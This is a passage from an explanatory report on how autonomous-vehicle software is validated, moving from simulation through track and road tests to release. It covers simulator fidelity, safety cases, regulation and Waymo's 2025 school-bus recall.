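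Some of the mismatch arose on the track, where a person had to start the dummy when a countdown ended because the equipment could not do it automatically. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues put the actual timings from four track runs into the simulator and simulated each run five times. On a scale that treats a metre and a second as equal, the largest mismatch between the real and simulated paths averaged between 5 and 11, depending on the run. Between identical simulations it averaged between 1 and 4, so most of the difference was a real gap between simulator and track rather than random variation in the simulator. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

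A car can also fail the same test in simulation and on the track for different reasons. The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning and one to prediction. The sixth, which ended in the collision, they attributed to Apollo failing to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. If the simulated car failed that test because of its planning, the agreement was partly luck, and an engineer who fixed the planning fault would not have fixed the perception fault.

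These results are dated, because the version of Apollo tested was from January 2019. Such comparisons are usually small because track tests take a lot of labor. In this one, eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day for about 25 runs.

Using a model car makes it cheaper to run many tests. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track with a simulated copy of both. The researchers added noise, blur, fog and other flaws to the camera images while the cars drove themselves. In 285 pairs of tests, the failures were equally severe in 58%, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Of the 86 tests passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical track.

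The simulator was too strict in tests with adversarial images, which contain patterns designed to make a neural network steer the wrong way. Results were worse in simulation in 16 of 36 pairs and worse in reality in none. Because the same simulator was too lenient in another kind of test, a single figure for its accuracy would have been misleading.

Results from a toy-sized car on an empty track are a poor guide to the false-pass rate of a commercial simulator. The researchers also trained separate copies of each driving network for simulation and the physical track, so some of the gap may come from differences in training. Their method for choosing physical tests could be more widely useful. They ran each network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and treated large differences between its outputs as a sign of uncertainty. Repeating only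 the more uncertain half of the simulated successes on the physical track would have found 21 of the 25 failures.

### When simulators disagree

Comparing two simulators costs far less than comparing a simulator with a track. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested one pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a minimal scene with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian. A search program generated 400 dangerous tests in each simulator, and the researchers repeated each set in the other. They called a result unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect the danger.

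| Test | Unsafe results that stayed unsafe | Safe results that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Made in PreScan, repeated in Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 133 of 171 (78%) |
| Made in Pro-SiVIC, repeated in PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 164 of 164 (100%) |

Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. Both simulators started them from equivalent positions and speeds but moved them differently. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian. Results from both simulators supported one broad conclusion, that the system failed whenever the car was travelling at 72 kilometres an hour or more. Nobody ran the tests on a road, so the experiment doesn't show which simulator was more accurate.

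Testers can use several simulators and concentrate on failures that occur in all of them. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping software would leave its lane. When the search used one simulator, 47% of the failures it found also occurred in the other two. When it used two together, the figure rose to 70%.

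Sorokin and colleagues call such failures "valid", meaning only that three simulators agreed on them. If all three leave out spray from a wet road, they will all give the same wrong result. The method also gives low priority to any failure that the simulators don't all reproduce, including a real fault that only one of them models. It should reduce false alarms but could let more false passes through.

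Simulated tests can also be flaky, meaning that the same scenario gives different results from run to run, which is a separate problem from fidelity. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, repeated 6,158 simulated scenarios with Apollo and found 187 in which a collision occurred in some runs but not others. In one, the car crashed in four of 20 runs. Researchers therefore have to repeat both the simulated and the real test before they attribute a mismatch to the reality gap.

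### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Closed-loop tests in CARLA take hours for each driving model, while open-loop tests on recorded drives are much quicker. If open-loop scores predicted closed-loop scores, developers could evaluate far more changes in a day.

The first results showed only a weak relationship between a neural network's steering error on recorded drives and how well it drove in a simulator. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of networks to steer in the CARLA simulator and found that two networks with the same error could drive very differently.

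The average size of a network's steering errors can be a poor guide to how well it drives, partly because the average ignores whether the errors cancel out. Steering errors of +1, −1, +1 and −1 degrees have an average size of one degree, and so do four errors of +1 degree, but the first car wobbles slightly while the second drifts out of its lane. Codevilla and colleagues found measures that tracked driving quality more than 60% better than the usual squared error. Testing the networks on images from cameras pointing left and right also helped, because those images resemble the view from a car that has gone off course.

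The problem recurred in a 2023 competition based on nuPlan. According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, the entry with the best open-loop rank drove poorly in a closed loop. They also describe research in which a simple network achieved some of the best open-loop scores on another dataset, nuScenes, using only the car's own speed and acceleration. It had no information about the road or traffic, so it could not have driven safely.

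A newer benchmark called NAVSIM is designed to be as fast as an open-loop test while scoring what matters for driving. It checks the software's plan for the next four seconds against recorded traffic, which does not react, rather than measuring the plan's distance from the human driver's path. Its score combines at-fault collisions, staying on the road, time-to-collision, progress and comfort in much the same way as nuPlan's.

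Wang and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch gathered published results for driving systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means two tests rank the systems in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop score | Systems |
|---|---|---|
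| Distance from the human's path | −0.36 | 7 |
| NAVSIM, full score | 0.90 | 8 |
| NAVSIM, progress only | 0.83 | 8 |
| NAVSIM, at-fault collisions only | 0.45 | 8 |

A smaller distance from the human's path is better, so a perfect correlation in the first row would be −1. With only seven systems, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance. The NAVSIM score had a much stronger correlation, but with only eight systems, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

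The eight systems also differ greatly in quality, with closed-loop scores from 46 to 89 out of 100, which makes it easy to rank the bad ones below the good ones. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation falls to 0.6. Two successive releases from one company are likely to be even closer in quality. Repeating Bench2Drive with the same model can change its score by about five points, more than the difference between some of the systems.

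NAVSIM's second version also scores whether a system obeys traffic lights, keeps to its lane and drives in the right direction. Wang and colleagues list both this version's score and a closed-loop score for only five systems, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.4. Five systems are too few to show that the second version predicts closed-loop scores less well than the first, but the result is no evidence that it has solved the problem of predicting them.

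The largest disagreement in the main comparison involved SafeDrive, which had the best scores of the eight systems for collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision, but came third in NAVSIM and fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of the score they used counts slow driving separately. SafeDrive may still have lost points by running out of time, though. A closed-loop score that depends heavily on finishing the route also measures more than safety. The collision scores may have predicted the closed-loop score badly partly because they hardly varied, from 97.8 to 99.5.

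Within one family of models, however, closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell, according to Waymo research cited by Wang and colleagues. The researchers improved the models by adding data and computing power. The pattern did not hold across different designs, and it may not hold when an engineer changes one behaviour and leaves the rest alone.

Recent surveys still advise against relying on open-loop results. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats them only as auxiliary indicators. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test on real logs with one closed-loop test in which traffic reacts. Closed-loop scores also have problems. *Comfortably Stuck* (October 2026) questions whether a check on passenger comfort still measures what its designers intended once developers move it into a closed-loop simulator.

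Codevilla's experiment and Bench2Drive both used the CARLA simulator for closed-loop driving. A high correlation there means that a quick test predicts the results of a slower, simulated one. It doesn't measure how well the slower test predicts driving on real roads, and errors in the two predictions can add up.

### Why new software is the hardest case

Developers check a simulator against past drives by earlier versions of the software. But they want to know how the new version will drive, and it may do things that no earlier version did.

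Suppose a simulator is built so that a car can brake at up to nine metres per second squared on any road, but the real limit on a certain wet road is five. The old software kept a long distance from other vehicles and never braked harder than three, so the simulated and real cars slowed down identically on every recorded drive, and the simulator passed its checks. The new software follows more closely and relies on hard braking. When both cars brake as hard as they can from 15 metres per second on the wet road, the simulated car stops in 12.5 metres, but the real one needs 22.5. The same simulator is now unsafe to rely on because the new software brakes harder than the old software did on any of the drives used to check it.

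Simulated results predict real driving less well when engineers use them to choose between versions of the software. If 20 versions are equally safe and each simulated score is a little too high or too low by chance, the version with the best score is the one with the most favourable error. On average, its score will be nearly two standard deviations too good. Training the software inside the simulator rewards whatever scores well there, including behaviour that works only because of a mistake in the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore advise keeping the data used to check a simulator separate from the data used to train the software or tune the simulator.

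Improving the simulator can also cause problems, because an update may make it more accurate in some conditions and change its results in others. Developers could repeat every comparison with reality after each change to the car, software or simulator, but they would again have to wait for road and track results. Lambertenghi and colleagues want methods to identify which earlier comparisons still apply. They suggest testing these methods against a full recheck to see how much physical testing they save and how many wrong verdicts they miss.

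In the braking example, engineers could have noticed that the new software often braked harder than the car had in any recorded drive, and then tested hard braking on a wet track. This approach works when they know which quantity to look at. Catching a difference is much harder when it lies in how a retrained network responds to an unusual camera image.

### What happens when the simulator leaves out a fault

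Suppose a company develops 1,000 candidate releases, and 50 of them contain a serious regression. Its simulator catches 90% of the bad releases and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Of the 860 releases that pass, 855 are good and five are bad, so the share with a serious regression falls from 5% to 0.6%.

If the simulator does not model the relevant fault, all 50 bad releases pass along with the 855 good ones, and 5.5% of the releases that pass are bad.

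| Simulator | Good releases that pass | Bad releases that pass | Share of passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of regressions | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Catches 90% of four-fifths of the regressions and none of the rest | 855 | 14 | 1.6% |
| Does not model the fault | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |

The last figure is higher than the 5% the company started with because the test removed only good releases. If its false alarms had also rejected 10% of the bad ones, the share of bad releases would have stayed at exactly 5%, and the company would have learned nothing from the test. The first and last cases look much the same to engineers, who see a long list of passed tests in both. The simulator rejects 14% of all releases in the first case and 9.5% in the last.

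The middle row shows the more realistic danger. A simulator that handles most kinds of fault well but misses one kind in five lets through nearly three times as many bad releases as the company expects. The company would probably have estimated the 90% from regressions it already knew about, and it may have improved the simulator to reproduce them. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how well the simulator catches faults that nobody has found yet.

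Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report false passes and false alarms separately. They propose public collections of tests run both in simulation and in reality, with the number of each kind of disagreement and a separate count for tests close to the pass mark. A combined figure such as "90% agreement" could describe a simulator whose errors are all false alarms, which waste engineers' time, or all false passes, which can put a dangerous car on the road.

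### How accurate a simulator needs to be

Defenders of simulation can reply that no model is accurate in every respect, and that a model needs to be accurate only for the claim engineers are testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues largely agree, and argue that finding failures, comparing versions, giving a pass or fail and estimating risk on the road need different evidence.

A simulator used to find failures only has to be right often enough to justify the time spent on false alarms. Fremont and colleagues' simulator met that standard. Engineers also don't need realistic camera images to test whether planning software that receives a pedestrian's correct position gives way. In such cases, a simplified simulation is enough as long as the simplified parts can't affect the result and engineers don't draw conclusions about those parts.

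Accurate results from several narrow tests don't necessarily show that the whole car is safe. One test might show that the perception software detects a pedestrian within half a second, and another that the planner stops the car in time if it receives the detection immediately. Both results can be correct and the complete car can still hit someone, because at 30 miles an hour it can travel nearly seven metres before the planner receives the detection.

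A second version of the reply is that the simulator only has to put releases in the right order. If it makes every release look safer than it is by the same amount, the error cancels out when engineers compare two of them:

simulated difference = real difference + (error for new release − error for old release)

Suppose the old release has an actual rate of eight crashes per million miles and the new one has ten. If the simulator understates both rates by three, it gives five and seven, which keeps them in the right order. But if the simulated tyres grip too well, and the new release benefits more because it brakes later, the simulator might understate its rate by six. The new release would then wrongly appear safer, with a rate of four against five for the old one.

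A simulator ranks two software releases correctly if its errors in estimating their crash rates differ by less than the real crash rates do. This is plausible for a small change to behaviour the simulator models well. It is least likely when the new release exploits a flaw in the simulator, because the error for that release is then much larger than for the old one. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that the better release is safe enough to use.

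Engineers can also correct a simulator's errors with a small number of real tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a method called Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique called control variates. Suppose a company wants a car's average stopping distance over a wide range of conditions. In 20 track tests the average is 31 metres. Simulations of the same 20 tests average 29.5 metres, and simulations of the full range average 30.5. The 20 tests were evidently a metre easier than average, so the corrected estimate is 32 metres. The simulator underestimates the stopping distance in the 20 tests by 1.5 metres, but this error doesn't affect the estimate because the calculation uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

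The benefit depends on how strongly the simulated and real results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.9 and simulations are plentiful, the technique removes about 81% of the variance, so 20 track tests give as precise an answer as about 100 would without it. The track tests have to use the new release, because the correlation may be different for software that drives differently. The technique works well for stopping distances, which every test produces, but not for fatal crashes, because a few dozen track tests would include none to compare with the simulated ones.

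## How a new version moves from simulation to public roads

Developers have to put a new version on public roads before they can be sure how often it will have serious crashes, because neither simulation nor track tests can establish this. They limit how far it drives until it has built up a driving record.

### What each stage can show

The table lists the usual stages, although teams often move back and forth between them. Developers rarely publish how long each stage takes, so each time is a rough figure based on one example.

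| Stage | Question it can answer | Rough time | What sends the version back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay and simulation | Does the software still handle known situations, and has anything got worse? | An hour to two days | A failed regression test or a higher predicted crash rate |
| Hardware rig | Does it run fast enough on the car's computer and cope with broken parts? | Six hours for 10,000 short events on ten rigs | Late commands or a wrong response to a fault |
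| Closed track | Does the real car brake, steer and detect objects as the simulator predicted? | A day for about 25 runs | A near miss, or a result that contradicts the simulation |
| Public road with safety drivers | Does it cope with ordinary traffic, and would any takeover have ended in a crash? | Days for common faults, over a year for rare ones | A dangerous mistake, real or simulated |
| Small part of the driverless fleet | Does it perform as predicted with nobody at the wheel? | Weeks | An unexpected dangerous event |
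| Whole fleet | Are crashes as rare as predicted? | Months to years | A serious crash or a pattern of violations |

Hardware tests are slower than simulation because the car's own computer runs in real time. But they can show what happens when a part breaks, which matters more when there is no driver to take over. Waymo's cars have duplicate braking and steering actuators, and a backup computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company tests the brakes and steering with and without faults, using rigs and a closed track.

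Test tracks are also useful for events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes tests with people crouching or lying in the lane, which its trucks rarely encounter on motorways.

Before removing the safety driver, Waymo estimates how the software would perform without one. It either re-simulates logs of earlier drives or tests the software on public roads and simulates what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Individual developers can run the re-simulations, but the road method is more credible because the software actually drives the car nearly all the time. Waymo considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient by itself.

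Some of the failures that send a version back are hard to fix because engineers cannot reproduce them. A tester at a Chinese carmaker told Song and colleagues about critical failures that appeared only occasionally, even under identical conditions. None of the nine practitioners in the study had a good general solution. Two also said time and resources affect how much testing they do.

### Why developers start with a small part of the fleet

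Suppose a new release has a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles, and the whole fleet drives two million miles a week. If 1% of the cars run the release, they drive 20,000 miles a week and the fault appears once every five weeks on average. If every car runs it, the fault appears 20 times a week.

The last column of the table assumes that the company needs three days to understand the first case and withdraw the release.

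| Share of the fleet | Cases per week | Time for a 95% chance of at least one case | Further cases before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 15 weeks | 0.09 |
| 10% | 2 | 10.5 days | 0.9 |
| 100% | 20 | 1 day | 8.6 |

A small release is safer mainly because companies take time to react. If the company could recognise the fault and withdraw the release immediately after the first case, there would be no others, however many cars were running the new version. With a three-day delay, the full fleet has nearly nine more cases before the release is withdrawn.

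Releasing a version in stages slows learning. Suppose the company keeps the release on 1% of its cars for two weeks and on 10% for another two. Those cars drive 440,000 miles in that time, which leaves only about a 1% chance that the fault never appears. But a fault that occurs once in ten million miles has a 96% chance of staying hidden until the full release. If engineers finish a new version every two weeks, they will have two more ready by the time of the full release.

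Favarò and colleagues describe several ways Waymo limits a new release. It can exclude difficult conditions, such as denser fog, and put the release on its cars gradually, with extra monitoring at first. It also sets a maximum mileage for the fleet and divides it between cities, partly because the same permitted conditions can be harder in one place than another. A mileage limit can keep the expected number of crashes low even when the crash rate is uncertain. If earlier tests show only that serious crashes happen less than once per million miles, a limit of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number below 0.1.

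A slow rollout also delays repairs, so a company has to release a fix faster when the version already on the road is dangerous. Figures for how long this takes are rare, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* shows that Waymo took 12 days, from November 5 to 17, 2025, to update every affected car after its vehicles had failed to wait for school buses.

Aurora planned its first driverless service in a similar way. According to *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, the company reduced the crew from two operators to one and then planned to send out an empty truck with nobody driving, followed by a truck with a customer's load, and only later to add more trucks. The service began at the end of April 2025 and had covered more than 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June, according to Aurora's *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Driverless operation at night followed that summer.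 By the zero-event formula, 20,000 miles without a particular kind of failure shows only that it happens less than once in about 6,700 miles. That is enough to find gross faults, but evidence about the trucks' risk of serious crashes had to come from other sources.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo reviews whether a version is ready before it makes a safety-relevant software update, expands into a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). The standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Waymo also maintains a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's approach.

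The review uses 12 criteria. Some concern the company's processes, such as cybersecurity and the tracking of known risks, and others concern the driving. Three of the driving criteria show how Waymo uses simulated and real evidence:

- For predicted collision risk, engineers combine real collisions and near-collisions with simulated ones to estimate a crash rate at each level of severity. They compare it with the rate for human drivers and with earlier releases.
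- For collision avoidance, they test the software in conflicts that other road users cause, and compare it with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Each group of scenarios has a minimum score, so a release can do worse than the model in some scenarios and still pass.
- For traffic rules, they estimate how often the car breaks a rule per mile, or how often it obeys one per encounter, from road monitoring or equivalent simulations.

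Some of this evidence comes from earlier releases that Waymo considers "behaviorally relevant" to the new one. The weight given to this earlier evidence depends on how much the software has changed, but the paper gives no rule for deciding when a change is large enough to make it irrelevant.

Waymo weighs the 12 results by judgment rather than by formula. The person responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides on the release, its mileage limits and the rollout plan. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them once the results are in. One poor indicator seldom blocks a release, but single events have blocked a whole deployment and restricted another that was already under way.

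Favarò and colleagues deliberately leave out the targets. They write "X%" for how common a type of dangerous scenario must be to get priority. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before agreeing on minimum values. The 2020 paper also describes the specific scenarios and metrics for collision avoidance as proprietary.

Without the targets, outsiders can tell what Waymo checks but not how strict the checks are. If the target for injury crashes were the human rate of 3.77 per million miles, a release could meet it with a rate more than five times the 0.67 in Waymo's record. The comparison with earlier releases should catch such a large regression, but Waymo does not disclose how big a regression would stop a release.

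### Aurora's safety case

Aurora divides the statement that its trucks are acceptably safe into smaller claims and requires evidence for each one. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving with an operator and almost 500 for driving without one. Staff first decide what would satisfy a claim. Teams then collect evidence, such as simulation results, road performance or proof that a backup brake works, and specialist assessors can ask for more before they close the claim. Deciding in advance what counts as enough evidence has the same advantage as Waymo's fixed targets.

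Aurora may still launch software that fails to meet a requirement. It can remove the risk, reduce it, or have its Safety Review Board accept it. The board can also restrict or postpone operations. This flexibility is reasonable for minor failures, but outsiders can't see which risks the board accepted.

One measure of progress that Aurora published stood at 97% at the end of October 2024, six months before the launch. It tracks how much of the safety case is complete, not the probability that the trucks are safe. If all of the almost 500 claims counted equally, about 15 would still have been open, and those could have been the hardest.

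Aurora has published the top four levels of its general framework. In June 2026, a company called Edge Case announced that it had spent three months auditing Aurora's safety case and found it well structured, consistent with industry practice and actively maintained. An outside audit is better than none, but these findings concern the quality of the argument more than the trucks' crash rate. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board, though Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports.

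Developers generally have no agreed way to decide when they have enough evidence. One engineer told Song and colleagues that the company released software in phases with mileage targets. An analyst at another company said it was hard to know how much road data was needed to show that a system was mature. Two of the study's nine participants relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear.

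### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

The most detailed official advice comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops vehicle rules used in many countries. Its guidance, the New Assessment/Test Method, combines simulation with track and road tests. It also describes a credibility assessment, in which a developer must show what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and how well it suits the test.

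According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidance recommends comparing simulated results with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios compared. In the earlier wet-road example, the developer had checked its simulator only against gentle braking, so under this guidance it would have to justify using the simulator for hard braking. Even a simulator that passes the comparison supports only a limited claim and doesn't prove that the car's perception works in all conditions.

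Putting the guidance into practice is harder. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that the responsible UN working party provides no methods or tools for this. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches to credibility and finds that they rely largely on what developers report about themselves, with few ways to check it independently. The approaches also assess single models, whereas a driving simulator links models of tyres, sensors and traffic, often from different suppliers.

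Binding UN rules for automated driving are close to taking effect. In June 2026, a UNECE forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They require credible test methods, including simulation, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The draft UN Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them have objected. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for a companion global technical regulation, which also requires a safety case and monitoring after release.

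The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 contains a similar credibility assessment for simulators and takes human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) notes that this baseline applies to the specific conditions in which the system will drive, but that it is unclear how developers should handle aspects of safety that accident statistics don't cover.

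The 2022 text gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 750 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, would need more than three and a half years to drive that far. A developer can't do this before approval, so its safety case depends on simulation and other indirect evidence, and on how carefully the authorities check that evidence.

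Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA has encouraged developers of automated driving systems to publish assessments covering 12 areas of safety, and Aurora's 2025 report is its fourth. These assessments are voluntary, so they do not require a company to prove that its simulator is accurate. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if the software proves unsafe, but only after it is already on the road.

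California requires companies to get permission in advance. The DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), and they require a more rigorous safety case. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the safety case must cover the vehicle's hardware, its software and the company's readiness to operate.

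Most of the evidence that a new version is safe has to come from the safety case, because the required test miles prove little about rare events. Driving 50,000 miles without a particular failure shows only that the failure happens less than once in about 16,700 miles. According to the California DMV, the rules also let it limit a company's fleet size and the locations, speeds and weather in which its cars drive. Developers use much the same limits in a staged release, but the DMV can impose them when a company won't.

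### Koopman's criticisms and Waymo's replies

Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. The company updated its software and issued a recall in December 2025, but the problem continued, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the violations exposed weaknesses in the process of moving new versions from simulation to public roads.

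In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman considers two possible explanations, without claiming to know which is true. If the fault had been there all along, Waymo either didn't know about it or hadn't fixed it. If it was new in autumn 2025, it got through validation, and the millions of miles behind Waymo's safety claims came from software that behaved differently around school buses.

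Waymo can partly answer the second point because it doesn't rely on its crash record to approve releases. But its readiness review also failed to prevent the violations. One of the review's 12 criteria measures the share of encounters in which the software obeys selected traffic rules. This is the right kind of measure for school buses, but Waymo has not published its results for them. The timing of a staged release could also matter, since a version that reaches the fleet in July will encounter few school buses until term starts.

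Koopman also asks why anyone should believe a company that announces another fix after earlier ones have failed. By his rough estimate, Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo said its November update had made the cars better than people at following these rules, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The two claims may cover different periods. Austin's school district reported at least five more violations after the update, so the fault remained, but calculating a violation rate would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

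While Waymo was looking for a fix, Austin's schools asked it to stop operating when school buses were active, and it refused. Koopman points out that it could also have put safety drivers back in the cars or used online bus trackers to avoid the buses. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he argues that suspending operations around school buses would have protected public trust.

Waymo replied that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In a statement to Bloomberg Government, it cited twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, and presented the recall as a sign of high standards. The pedestrian record is a good argument against withdrawing the cars altogether, since people would make many of the same trips in more dangerous cars. But keeping the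 cars away from school buses for a few hours a day would have given up little of that safety benefit, so the record is a weak argument against doing so.

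## What road operation found after release: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo's cars continued to commit school bus violations and drive into closed freeway lanes after the company had updated the software to prevent both. Both faults led to recalls, and Waymo's filings with NHTSA include enough dates to measure how long each step of the repair took.

A recall is a manufacturer's formal report that its vehicles have a safety defect, along with a plan to fix it. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so it can finish fixing a defect before it files the report.

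### From the August release to the hotfix

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no known problems around stopped school buses until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Most of the dates below come from Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA.

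| Date | Event | Days since the first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release | −33 |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly | About −7 |
| 22 September | First known case | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to deploy a hotfix | 38 |
| 5 November | First cars receive the hotfix | 44 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have it | 56 |
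| 2 December | Waymo decides on a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report | 79 |

In the first known case, a car slowed to five miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, but the company recognized it only later as the first example of this fault. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, drove around its front near children getting off, and passed the extended stop arm. The two may be the same event, since Waymo did not give a location for the first case in its filing. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about the Atlanta incident.

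In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out, and traced the rise to the August release. The filing doesn't give the exact date they found the cause, so it isn't clear whether this was before NHTSA started asking questions.

Waymo attributes 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. At that rate, a test fleet with safety drivers covering 50,000 miles a week would have taken about 24 weeks to encounter one such event in ordinary driving. The driverless fleet had its first known case about a week after the release was widely deployed. But a stopped school bus is easy to stage, so engineers could test the situation on a closed track or in simulation as often as they liked.

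The fault illustrates why regressions are hard to predict from the change that causes them. An engineer who checked only the new predictions might have found them more accurate on average than the old ones, but the dangerous behaviour appeared when another part of the software acted on them.

The repair was fast and reached the first cars six days after Waymo decided to deploy it. It was a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and it changed the software so that it no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo reported that validation was successful but did not describe the tests. It then installed the hotfix in stages.

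### Violations after the hotfix

On 20 November, lawyers for the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). They counted five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had assured them that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

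These five cases are weaker evidence against the hotfix than they seem, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November, and some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The cases do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, just over eight hours a day. Waymo refused and disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, also asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. According to Shepardson (2025), *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles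 Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, the company said the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", which is a weaker claim than saying the fault was gone.

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said there were "another two or three violations" after the test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

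A session like that can reveal a frequent fault but can't rule out an occasional one. Suppose the two cars made 100 approaches and stopped correctly every time. By the zero-event formula, they could still fail in up to 3% of encounters. If Waymo's cars in Austin met 200 stopped buses a week, that would mean up to six violations a week. A car park also lacks the surrounding traffic that might cause the software to classify the car as blocking someone.

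By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than about eight weeks earlier. Excluding holidays, that period was perhaps five school weeks. At the district's earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, about seven or eight would have been expected, and the chance of seeing five or fewer without any improvement was 24%. However, that average covers the whole term. If all 19 earlier violations happened after 22 September, the rate before the letter was more than two a week, and a real improvement looks more likely. Either way, Austin had too few violations to show quickly how well the hotfix had worked.

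Austin could count violations because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates, told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its school buses. The cars may have behaved better there, or fewer people may have been checking.

The cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin, mostly by human drivers. Waymo's cars account for a tiny share of these passes, but they are also a small share of the city's traffic, so the counts alone don't show whether they were better or worse than human drivers.

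### The wrong answer from a remote assistant

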